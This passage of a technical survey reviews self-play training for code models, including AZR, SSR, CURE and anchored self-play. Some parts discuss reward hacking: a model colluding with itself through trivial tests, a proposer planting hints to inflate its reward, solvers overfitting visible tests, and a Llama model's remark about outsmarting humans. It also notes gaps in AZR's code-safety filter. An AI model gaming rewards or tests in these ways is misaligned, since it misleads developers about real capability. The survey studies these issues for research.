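The table shows single-attempt accuracy on an easier and a harder benchmark, before and after training. The papers used different prompts and sets of problems, so the gains within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows.

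| Method and starting model | Models trained | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Human-made answers used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol-Ver, Llama 3.1 8B | One | MBPP: 38.6% to 41.0% | LiveCodeBench: 18.2% to 27.2% | None |
| CURE, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | One | MBPP: 76.3% to 78.5% | LiveCodeBench: 33.5% to 40.5% | Tests for every problem |
| Code-A1, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Two | MBPP+: 72.0% to 74.5% | BigCodeBench: 49.4% to 52.5% | A solution for every problem |
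| ZeroCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, best rule | One | MBPP: 83.6% to 84.9% | LiveCodeBench: 15.1% to 20.5% | None |
| ZeroCoder with recalibration | One | MBPP: 83.6% to 84.9% | LiveCodeBench: 15.1% to 23.5% | Solutions and tests for ten problems |

The argument for using two models is that a single model could collude with itself. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that if one model writes tests while looking at its own program, it will learn to write trivial tests that the program passes. This differs from gaming or tampering with tests that somebody else supplied, because the model writes the useless tests itself. Their single-model baseline therefore hides the program from the model when it writes tests. They never ran a single model that could see its program, so their experiments don't measure collusion.

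The risk of collusion depends on how training rewards the two roles. If it adds the test writer's and program writer's rewards together, an easy test can raise the total by helping the program pass. CURE compares tests only with other tests, so a test that accepts every program brings its writer no reward, however much the program's reward rises. Giving the two roles separate weights doesn't prevent them from misreading the task in the same way if both start as copies of the same model.

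Code-A1 scored only slightly higher than the single-model baseline. Averaged across three benchmarks, it scored 57.0% against the baseline's 55.9% at 1.5B parameters, and 70.7% against 70.4% at 7B. When the researchers hid the program from Code-A1's test writer, the 1.5B average fell to 55.0%, slightly below the baseline. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting the test writer see the program, and using two models may matter mainly because it makes this safer.

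Code-A1's 7B model also outscored CURE's 14B model, 70.7% to 68.1%, but its starting model already scored 68.4% before this training. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

For a developer without reference solutions, the simpler choice is to have the same model write both the code and the tests, with the tests based only on the request. When reference solutions are available, giving the program to a separate test-writing model is worth trying.

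### Auditing a self-written test suite

An audit of a model's tests needs programs that a person or a trusted test suite has confirmed are correct. Running the model's tests on these programs shows how often the tests raise false alarms. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports this rate next to the share of bugs caught, which is good practice because a suite that rejects every program also catches every bug.

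The right fix for a false alarm depends on its cause. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) distinguishes three causes: tests that demand something the specification doesn't require, a missing or misleading specification, and crashes in the test's own setup. Only the second calls for a change to the request.

The other half of the audit is mutation testing, which measures how many planted bugs the suite catches:

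$$\text{kill rate} = \frac{\text{planted bugs caught}}{\text{planted bugs}}$$

For the second-largest function, one could plant three bugs: keep duplicates, omit the check for a list with only one distinct value, and return the second-smallest value. A test suite that contains only [3, 5, 8] catches none of them, since the list has no duplicates and 5 is both its second-largest and second-smallest number. Adding [3, 8, 8] catches two, and adding [8, 8] catches the third. Some planted changes don't alter the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them and the count should exclude them.

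Coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is a poor substitute because a test can run a line without checking its result. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that writes tests to catch planted bugs. Engineers accepted more than 70% of its tests, and many of these caught more planted bugs without running any new lines.

Looking for obviously empty tests isn't enough to find the bad ones. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests written by a Qwen3 model and found that only 0.06% contained a check that always succeeds. The tests fell mainly into two groups, those that most programs passed and those that most failed. A test that most programs failed may be demanding or wrong, and running it on a program known to be correct helps to tell which.

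Small planted bugs don't represent every mistake a model makes, so the audit should also include wrong programs that the model wrote itself, especially ones where it misread the request. The developer can then use the measured pass rates to calculate how likely a program that passes is to be right. If the suite accepts 95% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones, and 40% of the model's programs are right, a program that passes has an 86% chance of being right. The sample has to be large enough for the measured rates to be reliable. A suite that catches all of 20 randomly chosen bugs could still miss up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

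## Setting up self-play between a task proposer and a solver

A model that writes both a program and its tests from a request in English can misread the request in both. Absolute Zero avoids most of this problem by not using English requests. The model proposes a program and an input, and the output Python returns is the correct answer by definition. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), one model is both proposer and solver, and training improves it in both roles at once.

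### One program, three tasks

A round starts with the proposer. Its prompt contains six programs from earlier rounds and asks for a new one that differs from them, together with one input. Suppose it writes this version of the second-largest function and the input [3, 8, 8]:

```python
def f(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

Python runs the function, which returns 3. The system now has a program, an input and an output, and it can make a task by hiding any one of them from the solver.

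1. **Deduction** hides the output. The solver sees the function and [3, 8, 8] and has to work out the answer, 3, without running the code.
2. **Abduction** hides the input. The solver sees the function and the output 3, and has to find a list that produces it. The list [3, 4] is as good as [3, 8, 8], so the system runs the function on the solver's list and compares outputs.
3. **Induction** hides the program. The proposer takes a stored program and writes ten inputs for it, plus a message to help the solver. Python computes the ten outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, and has to write a function that gives the right output for all ten inputs.

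In practice, the proposer writes separate programs for deduction and abduction, and only induction reuses stored ones.

The five hidden pairs make it harder to pass an induction task with a program that fits only the visible pairs. If the visible lists have no repeated values, the solver could write a program that mishandles duplicates, but that program would fail on the hidden input [3, 8, 8]. A program that just looks up the five visible answers would also fail.

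Induction can still bring back the problem of misreading because the system doesn't check the message. Suppose the stored program sorts the list without removing duplicates, so it returns 8 for [3, 8, 8], but the message specifies the second-largest distinct number. A solver that follows the message writes a function that returns 3, and the system marks it wrong if that list is among the ten inputs. Deduction and abduction don't have this weakness because the code itself defines the task.

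### Checking and storing tasks

AZR checks each proposed task in three ways before giving it to the solver. These checks form its task filter, which selects the self-made tasks that training may use.

The validity check runs the program on its input and rejects the task if the program crashes or returns nothing. The function above would fail this check with the input [8, 8]. For an induction task, the check rejects the task if the program crashes on any of the ten inputs.

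The safety check provides weak protection. It rejects programs that mention certain Python modules, such as those that start other processes. Zhao and colleagues give shutil, which can delete files, as an example of a banned module, but their printed list of 15 banned names omits it. They recommend running the code in a separate service, and a developer should do that from the start.

The determinism check runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, since a stored answer is useless if the program's output keeps changing. A program that picks one of two values at random still passes half the time, though the ban on Python's random module blocks the easiest way to write one. Both runs also take place in the same Python session, so a program that lists a set of words in Python's internal order can pass, then give a different order after Python restarts. Running the program in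 two fresh sessions would catch many of these cases.

The filter is essential, since self-play without one collapses irreversibly whatever the reward, according to *Survive or Collapse* (2026).

Every task that passes goes into a store, whether or not it earns the proposer a reward. The store supplies the example programs in the proposer's prompt and the programs for induction. Each training step needs 64 valid tasks of each type, and if the proposer produces fewer, the rest come from the store. To start the store, the untrained model writes 256 tasks, beginning from a single example program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues draw examples from the store at random, after seeing signs of collapse when they favoured recent ones.

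### Rewarding the two roles

To score a proposed task, the solver attempts it eight times. If s is the solve rate, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver correctly predicts the output for [3, 8, 8] in all eight attempts, and 0.75 if the solver writes the function correctly from examples in two of eight attempts.

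Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but the highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. The proposer still has a reason to avoid extremely hard tasks, because they usually produce no successes at all. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

$$1 - p - (1-p)^n$$

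With eight attempts per task, the proposer's expected reward is highest when p, the solver's chance of success on each attempt, is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, it would be highest at about 0.06. Adding attempts to measure the solve rate more precisely therefore also pushes the proposer towards harder tasks.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a response that breaks the format. A proposal that fails the checks counts as a format error. AZR's reward for tasks that are too easy or too hard is less clear. *CompassPlay* (2026), which reuses AZR's training loop, describes a fixed penalty for them instead of a reward of zero, so it is worth checking the released code as well as the formula before copying the method.

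### Comparing like with like

AZR can't compare attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, because it trains the solver on only one attempt per task and uses the other eight just to measure difficulty. Instead, it compares each response with the average for the same role and task type:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}}$$

Here r is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that combination of role and task type. Two roles and three task types give six baselines. A single baseline could make a good solution to an induction task look mediocre because deduction tasks were easier at the time, and could make a good proposal look poor because solvers can get higher rewards than proposers.

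Suppose 40 of the 64 deduction answers in a training step are right and the other 24 are wrong but in the required format. The average reward is 0.44 and the standard deviation 0.73, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29.

A side effect, which GRPO avoids, is that a right answer to a trivial deduction task gets the same +0.77 as a right answer to a difficult one. The task filter doesn't remove easy tasks either, so only the proposer's reward discourages them.

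### Results

The table shows the scores that Zhao and colleagues report before and after training. The code average covers HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, and the maths average covers six sets of problems.

| Starting model | Code average | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | Maths average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 to 31.6 | 0.0 to 8.5 | 31.7 to 35.4 | 3.4 to 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 to 54.9 | 20.0 to 24.4 | 67.1 to 71.3 | 18.8 to 26.5 |
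| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 to 55.2 | 17.5 to 25.3 | 73.2 to 71.3 | 27.5 to 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 to 61.6 | 19.9 to 31.7 | 80.5 to 83.5 | 23.9 to 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.5 to 58.2 | 21.7 to 35.2 | 78.0 to 70.7 | 28.7 to 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 to 63.6 | 31.4 to 39.0 | 76.8 to 80.5 | 20.2 to 43.0 |

Both averages rose for every model, but some benchmark scores fell. On HumanEval+, the two Qwen models without specialised code training dropped by 1.9 points at 7B and 7.3 at 14B. The 7B coder model made almost four fifths of its gain on code on LiveCodeBench and improved by only 0.3 points on MBPP+.

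For code, self-play did about as well as training on human-written problems. CodeR1, the best rival trained on human coding data, used 12,000 problems and rose from 56.3 to 61.3. AZR gained the same 5.0 points and finished 0.3 points higher because its starting model scored 0.3 points higher. This comparison is approximate because an appendix lists a different variant of the starting model for CodeR1. One version of AceCoder is a closer comparison because it started from the same coder model as AZR. It reached 60.0 using 22,000 human-made examples.

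The maths result is more surprising, since AZR was trained only on code. CodeR1's maths average is 3.5 points below that of its listed starting model, while AZR's 7B coder model gained 15.2 points. This gain is large partly because the coder model started so low. The ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B already scored 37.0, close to AZR's final 39.1, and the best model trained on maths problems scored 45.8. Three of the six maths sets are small contests with 100 problems in total. AZR solved 13 more of these than its starting model, which accounts for about two fifths of the gain in the average.

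AZR raised Llama's overall score, the mean of the code and maths averages, by only 3.2 points, compared with about 10 for the 7B coder model. SimpleRL-Zoo, which used 8,500 human-made maths problems, raised Llama's score by 4.5 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger starting models gain more from AZR, but Qwen models may also respond unusually well to reinforcement learning in general.

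### Removing parts of the loop

Zhao and colleagues retrained the plain 7B model with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Code average | Maths average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction only | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No stored examples in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Only the solver trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
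| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The choice of tasks mainly affected maths performance. No change moved the code average by more than a point, which is too little to rank the versions on code.

Training only the solver gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full method. The model still wrote its own tasks in that version but received no reward for writing good ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that proposer training may not be the most important part of the method.

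Several additions also failed to help. Extra rewards for complex programs, or for programs unlike the examples in the prompt, made no significant difference. Neither did a fourth type of task, in which the solver had to predict which error a program would raise. The researchers also asked the proposer to build new programs out of stored ones, hoping that tasks would get steadily harder, but it often wrote a wrapper that returned the old program's output unchanged. Starting the store with problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, raised coding scores early on, but these scores levelled off at about the same point as without the problems, and maths scores ended lower.

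Some of the proposer's programs contained hints, in comments that explained the code or in global variables that could give away the answer. Removing either made results worse, so the final version leaves both in. Zhao and colleagues suggest that comments make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. The proposer also has an incentive to include hints. If a hint raises the number of successes from zero to one in eight, the proposer's reward rises from 0 to 0.875. A low solve rate can therefore mean that the solver sometimes finds the hint, rather than that the task is at the right level of difficulty.

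### What "zero data" leaves out

The name Absolute Zero refers to the training tasks. People wrote none of them except the one-line starting program, and no stronger model supplied answers. In the abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe this more exactly as training without "external human or distillation data", though the method still depends on a lot of human work.

Pretraining contributes the most. Before self-play begins, the model has learned to write Python from text and code that people produced. A model that couldn't already write working functions would rarely pass the validity check. The coder models had seen more code, and at 7B the coder model gained more than the plain one on both averages.

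People also wrote the Python interpreter, which supplies every right answer, and chose the three task types. Two of these closely match existing benchmarks in which models predict a program's output or find its input. The prompts contain more guidance than the name suggests. They include instructions to write programs that take several steps of reasoning to follow, and they recommend trees, heaps, graphs, dynamic programming and backtracking, which are standard topics in computer science courses. Zhao and colleagues didn't test how well the loop works without this guidance.

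Such a loop also needs human oversight, because nobody reads most of what the model writes and the three checks apply only to its code. While designing a puzzle, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This may be an exaggerated version of the prompt, which describes the puzzle as an IQ test for a test subject.

### Replications and later comparisons

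Independent tests of AZR also found gains, but usually smaller ones. In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) ran the released 7B coder model on 216 LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to February 2025. It scored 17.5% pass@1, up from 13.6% for the starting model. That 3.9-point gain is about a third of the 11.8 points in the original test, although the original test covered a longer period and scored one answer per problem instead of averaging over many.

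Ordinary reinforcement learning on 601 older LiveCodeBench problems reached 18.9% or 20.4%, depending on how the researchers chose the saved version of the model to test. Self-play therefore produced a gain roughly three fifths to three quarters as large as training on real problems did. Both methods benefited from choosing a version by its benchmark scores. Jana and colleagues averaged three runs, and they note that Zhao and colleagues picked their version from a single run.

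*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) used AZR's code to study coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Self-play improved pass@k when k was small, but at large k the models did as well or slightly better without it. So AZR seems to make a model more consistent at solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

They also found that the proposer improved in one respect, as its tasks from later in training were harder for both the trained and the untrained 7B model. When Chae and colleagues changed the reward to peak at a solve rate of 50%, accuracy on their validation set fell by 2%. This suggests that aiming for a 50% solve rate has no obvious advantage, though such a small drop doesn't show that AZR's original reward is the best one.

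*SAGE* (2026), which used AZR as a baseline, reports that AZR's gains on other models were inconsistent. The maths average for Qwen3-4B-Base dropped significantly.

Self-play results can mislead, as a small-scale attempt to reproduce the method shows. In *reproducing absolute zero*, Wingard describes a five-day project in which three people trained a 3B model on one family of modular arithmetic problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points. But the proposer struggled with the required format until around step 180 of 200, and whenever it got the format wrong, the solver practised on problems the team had generated in advance. Most of the gain therefore probably came from ordinary reinforcement learning. When the proposer learned the format, accuracy on the held-out problems dropped. Recording how many of the solver's tasks come from the current proposer would help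 show whether self-play is responsible for a gain.

The most careful rerun is in *CompassPlay*, which trained the 7B coder model three times with AZR's reward and once with only the solver trained. The scores are averaged over the last quarter of a 200-step run to avoid selecting the best point in the run. The benchmarks differ from the original ones, so the scores should only be compared within the table.

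| Version | Code average | Maths average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Only the solver trained (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| AZR (three runs) | 56.9 | 47.7 |

Training the proposer added 1.9 points on code and nothing on maths. AZR's scores varied between runs by 0.7 points on code and 1.1 on maths, and the solver-only version was run only once, so even the gain on code is uncertain. On AMC23, one of the small contests, AZR's average fell from 45.0 to 43.9, whereas the original paper reports a rise from 40.0 to 57.5.

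The same paper argues that the solve rate is a limited guide, because two equally hard tasks can differ in how much they teach. The proposer can also drift towards tasks that are hard but useless. *CompassPlay* instead rewards tasks according to how closely their effect on the model matches that of 32 reference maths problems. This raised the averages to 58.4 on code and 50.4 on maths. The reference problems are human-made and come with solutions, so the method is no longer fully "zero data".

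For a first version, a developer can train the model only as a solver and still have it write the tasks as it improves. In *CompassPlay*, this solver-only run took 70 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for AZR, but the saving was this small only because the run still measured every task's solve rate. Those measurements took 44% of the time in an AZR training step. A loop that doesn't reward the proposer can skip them, unless the developer wants the solve rates for filtering tasks. Proposer training is worth adding if it beats this simpler loop over several runs with the same number of GPU-hours.

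## Self-play on real codebases: planting and repairing bugs

Absolute Zero's tasks are short, self-contained functions. A model that practises on them may learn Python thoroughly but learns little about how the parts of a large program depend on one another. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, by researchers at Meta and two American universities, applies self-play to real codebases. In Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), one model breaks a working program and then tries to repair it. Every bug it plants has a known solution because the code worked before the model changed it.

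### Planting a bug

The model begins as proposer in a container, an isolated copy of a repository with the software it needs already installed. It has to work out for itself which programming language the project uses and how to run the tests. Once it finds a set of tests that pass, it breaks the code. Depending on the prompt, it either deletes files or large pieces of code, or looks through the project's history and undoes past fixes or improvements. The project must still run, so the model also repairs trivial damage such as broken imports.

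The model then deletes or weakens some of the tests that reveal the damage, so the planted bug resembles a real one that a project's tests fail to catch.

Suppose one file in a repository contains a helper that drops repeated values. Another contains the second-largest function, which calls the helper and returns nothing if fewer than two values remain. The model could make the helper return its input unchanged, delete the check for too few values, and remove the test that expects 3 for [3, 8, 8]. It would submit this bug as five files:

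- a patch that adds the bug to the code
- a patch that weakens the tests
- a script that runs the chosen tests
- a program that converts the test output into a list of passes and failures
- a list of the test files to restore before grading

SSR, too, relies on some human data, although it doesn't need written bug reports or instructions for running the tests. The proposer has to find a minimum number of passing tests in each repository, and people wrote most of those tests.

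### Checking that the bug is real

The system checks the bug by running the submitted files. The original code must pass enough tests, and the bug must change enough files and make enough of those tests fail. Weakening the tests must make some of those failures disappear.

A further check tests whether every changed file contributes to the bug. The system starts from the fully broken code, restores one file at a time and reruns the original tests. If restoring a file doesn't make at least one failing test pass, the system rejects the whole bug. This stops the proposer from using irrelevant edits to reach the minimum number of changed files.

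The validation check can also reject genuine bugs. In the example, restoring the helper makes the test for [3, 8, 8] pass. Restoring only the check for too few values doesn't fix the test for [8, 8], because the broken helper still returns two values. SSR accepts the bug only if some other test, such as one for [5], depends on that check alone. It therefore excludes some bugs that require the solver to repair two files together before any test passes, although these would be useful practice.

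### Repairing the bug

The same model, now acting as solver, receives the broken code and the weakened tests. The system first deletes the project's version history, because the model could look up the original code there. The prompt contains the test-weakening patch in reverse, so that the deleted tests appear as additions, and an instruction to make the code pass them. It includes no English description of the bug. In the example, the model would see a test whose correct result for [3, 8, 8] is 3 and would have to find out why the function returns 8.

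Before grading the repair, the system restores the listed test files, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The solver can see every test used for grading, so it could write code that handles only the tested inputs. The researchers didn't observe this, but they suggest hiding some of the tests in future versions.

Failed repairs become new tasks, which the researchers call higher-order bugs. The system applies the failed patch on top of the original damage and has the model repair the result. These bugs are closer to the ones developers create than deleted code is, because they contain mistakes the model made while trying to write correct code. The system doesn't build further bugs from failed repairs of higher-order bugs, since the results would be more likely to overlap with existing bugs.

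### Rewarding the proposer

The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s over the solver's attempts, typically eight:

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table compares this with Absolute Zero's reward for a valid task.

| Successes in eight | SSR's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
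|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 7 | −0.575 | 0.125 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 0 |

For valid tasks, SSR's reward is 1.8 times Absolute Zero's, minus 0.8, so the two rewards rank these tasks in the same order and are highest at the same level of difficulty. But a valid task that is too easy or too hard earns 1 point more than an invalid one under Absolute Zero, and only 0.2 more under SSR.

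### The main experiment

The researchers started with a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning. They trained it for 150 steps on 512 H100 GPUs, using 448 to generate attempts and 64 to update the model. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked GitHub issues that has since lost most of its value as a test of the strongest models. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 problems are more complex, its score rose by 7.8 points.

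The baseline was the same model trained in the same containers on human-written issue descriptions, with the tests and the commands for running them supplied. Self-play SWE-RL stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe problems in English and only the baseline had been trained on such descriptions. The standard error when comparing two models on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so the 10.4-point gain is clearly real. The lead over the baseline is less certain at any one stage of training. Its persistence throughout training is better evidence, although successive versions from one run aren't independent.

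The researchers also tried having the model write issue descriptions for its bugs, but these copied the tests, made little sense and became nearly identical to one another. Training on only 23 repositories from the benchmarks, in versions that predated the test problems, worked no better than training on a larger number of other repositories. Longer training runs became unstable and the model produced gibberish, so it isn't clear how far the gains would have continued.

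### Which parts of the loop matter

Training the model only to plant bugs made it worse at solving issues. Training it only to repair bugs, using valid and solvable ones from earlier self-play runs, was less effective than full self-play. The researchers attribute this to full self-play producing new tasks as the model changes. But the repair-only model also got no practice at finding tests and working out what would break them, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

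The type of bug also affected the results. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and this prompt produced the weakest trained model. Deleting large pieces of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past changes worked best. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes a system for producing such tasks in bulk, also warns that a small edit, such as flipping a comparison, can pass every execution check and still teach a model little.

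Cursor, which makes a code editor, also uses deletion to train its Composer 2.5 model. In some of the training tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it, with tests providing the reward. Cursor says that creating synthetic tasks on a large scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking.

Surprisingly, the trained model did almost as well when the researchers replaced the proposer's reward formula with a reward of 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one. They suggest that the formula helped little because a single noisy number carries too little information about what made a bug hard. This agrees with the reruns of Absolute Zero, in which training the proposer added little. But SSR's proposer did learn to pass the checks, and because it shares weights with the solver, its bugs changed as the solver improved.

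A developer can therefore start with the simpler reward. This saves little computation here, unlike in Absolute Zero, because the solver also trains on the attempts used to measure the solve rate.

### Smaller reruns

Two other teams ran SSR as a baseline for their own methods and found smaller gains. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3.5-9B, with 12,000 validated tasks in each of three rounds. The model's score rose from 42.6% to 47.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 17.2% to 20.7% on SWE-Bench Pro. Absolute Zero, adapted to the same setting, peaked at 45.0% on Verified in the second round and then fell to 44.4%. SSR kept improving for longer but had nearly levelled off at 48.0% by the fifth round. Xiao and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the fixed set of repositories, which yields increasingly redundant tasks.

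*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of SSR with a much smaller budget and only 101 source issues, and raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Of that 1.4-point gain, 0.5 points had appeared by the end of a warm-up on another model's repairs. The remaining 0.9 points is less than the variation between evaluation runs, about 1.3 points, so self-play itself may have added almost nothing.

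Their test on 63 planted bugs helps explain why. The model attempted each bug four times, failing every time on 47 and succeeding every time on three. Under GRPO, it could learn only from the other 13, where results were mixed. Some of the 47 may have looked impossible because the model had so few attempts. A model that can fix a bug 10% of the time will fail all of four attempts 66% of the time, and all of eight attempts 43% of the time. A stronger model fixed 17 of the 47 at least once in four attempts, so at least those 17 were solvable.

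These reruns suggest that the 10-point gain depends on scale, the starting model or both, and that a small team shouldn't expect to match it. They don't refute the original result, because both teams were testing rival methods and had less reason to tune SSR. The original experiment also began with a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, which may have left more room for improvement.

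### Drift towards unrealistic bugs

Tests can show that an edit broke a program, but not whether a programmer would ever have made that mistake. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when tests are the only limit on the proposer. Their setting is much smaller than SSR's. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B receives a correct Python function and may edit it in any way, as long as the result runs and fails at least one test. The same model then tries to repair the bug four times, with the task description and the test output in its prompt. The proposer receives a reward of 1 if some of the repairs succeed and others fail.

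They built BugSourceBench to measure the effect on different kinds of bugs. It presents the same programming tasks with bugs from four sources. For the first, two annotators added bugs to correct solutions by making one to four small edits. For the second, annotators edited incorrect programs written by GPT-5 mini. The other two sources are incorrect programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b wrote while trying to solve the tasks. The main test has 127 tasks, each with a bug from every source.

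The table shows the share of bugs that each version of the 7B model fixed in one attempt. "Repair training only" means the untrained model supplied the bugs, with some reference bugs mixed in, and training improved only the solver.

| Version | Human-made | Human-edited | Qwen's errors | gpt-oss's errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
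| Repair training only | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
| Plain self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

Before training, the model repaired more than half of the annotators' bugs but only 7.1% of its own mistakes. This is further evidence that a model has trouble repairing its own errors, even when it is given the failed tests.

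Choi and colleagues conclude that plain self-play improves repair of synthetic bugs and worsens repair of human-made ones. In the table, however, plain self-play scores higher than the untrained model on human-made bugs. Their conclusion fits the course of training better. As training went on, the proposer's bugs became harder and the solver got better at fixing them, but fix rates on the benchmark rose at first and later fell, with the largest falls for the two human sources. The table may differ because the researchers used a separate set of tasks to choose which version of each model to test.

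The size of the decline is also uncertain. With DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B as the starting model, plain self-play lowered the score on human-made bugs from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of one task. In another comparison with the Qwen model, plain self-play scored 31.7% on those bugs, half the main result, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Giving the proposer and solver separate weights didn't prevent the drift in that comparison, so shared weights are probably not the cause of the drift.

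### Anchoring self-play to real bugs

Anchored Self-Play uses a reference set of bugs from the four sources, taken from training tasks that don't appear in the test. In some training episodes, the solver repairs a reference bug instead of a generated one. The proposer gets a bonus when its bug is more realistic than its recent ones, as measured by similarity to the reference set. To calculate the bonus, the system converts each edit into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it, and averages its similarity to the five nearest reference edits. It then subtracts a running average of this score for recent bugs.

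Anchoring raised the average fix rate by 7.0 points, from 29.1% with plain self-play to 36.1%. Its two parts worked much better together. On their own, reference bugs for the solver raised the average to 29.5%, and the similarity bonus raised it to 30.9%. Most of the improvement was on bugs made by models. On human-made bugs, anchored self-play led by 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks.

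The full reference set contained 900 bugs, as many as there were training tasks, but 50 were enough for a gain. A set of only human-made bugs gave the best score on those bugs, 67.5%, but lowered the average to 34.4%.

Part of the advantage comes from practising on the same kinds of bugs that appear in the test. On unfamiliar bugs, the advantage remained but was much smaller. On DebugBench, an outside collection of bugs in programming-contest solutions, the anchored model fixed 60.3%, compared with 58.7% for plain self-play and 55.0% for the untrained model.

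The term "human-made" can also mislead, because the annotators broke correct code on purpose, under instructions to imitate realistic mistakes. The models' errors are the only unedited accidental bugs in the benchmark, and anchoring helped most on them.

### Why both papers can be right

SSR improved steadily on real issues, while Choi and colleagues found that plain self-play eventually drifts away from realistic bugs. The likeliest explanation is that SSR's solver practises rebuilding human code, because its proposer mostly deletes code that people wrote or restores older versions of it. SSR's results were worst when the researchers removed the guidance to delete or restore code and simply asked for bugs, which is close to what Choi and colleagues did.

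Choi and colleagues also tested a version that limited the proposer to a set of mechanical changes to the code's structure. Its average fix rate was 23.4%, below the untrained model's, so limiting the proposer's choices isn't enough by itself. SSR's limits probably help because they keep the tasks close to code and changes from real projects.

The papers also measured different things. SSR's scores are totals over many issues, so gains on some kinds of bug could hide a decline on another. Plain self-play also raised the average in Choi and colleagues' experiment, and they saw the problem only when they scored each source separately over time.

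Training length may also matter. The decline came late in a run that went through the same 900 small tasks about ten times. SSR worked with whole repositories, which offer far more places to plant a bug. Instability prevented longer SSR runs, and the system might have begun to drift if training had continued. Nobody has yet tested these explanations directly. Doing so would require running SSR for longer and scoring it on bugs from several sources.

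### Using accidental bugs

Models can also produce realistic bugs by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 either to plant a bug or to add a feature without breaking anything. When a new feature broke an existing test, they kept the result as a bug. These accidental bugs changed 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for planted ones, and Claude could fix fewer of them.

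They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on Claude's successful repairs, after a first round of training on other bugs. Adding 1,200 repairs of planted bugs left its score on SWE-bench Verified at 49.9%, while adding the same number of repairs of accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%. The advantage may come as much from the accidental bugs' difficulty as from their realism. It didn't hold for a 14-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 41.1% to 40.4% with the accidental bugs. The training was also imitation of a stronger model rather than self-play.

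In *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), people preferred bugs that a model made by accident while rewriting existing code to bugs that it introduced by modifying the code directly. This supports the idea that accidental bugs look more natural. Bugs from adding features also seemed realistic, but many attempts produced no usable bug, so they are inefficient to collect.

Collecting accidental bugs from SSR's failed repairs takes less compute, since the solver produces those repairs anyway. None of SSR's ablations measured how much these bugs contribute, so a developer who uses them should compare runs with and without them. Developers can also draw on a project's record of fixed bugs, using some as the reference set and keeping others out of training to test whether the model is still improving on real mistakes.

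## Choosing the solver's reward and filtering its tasks

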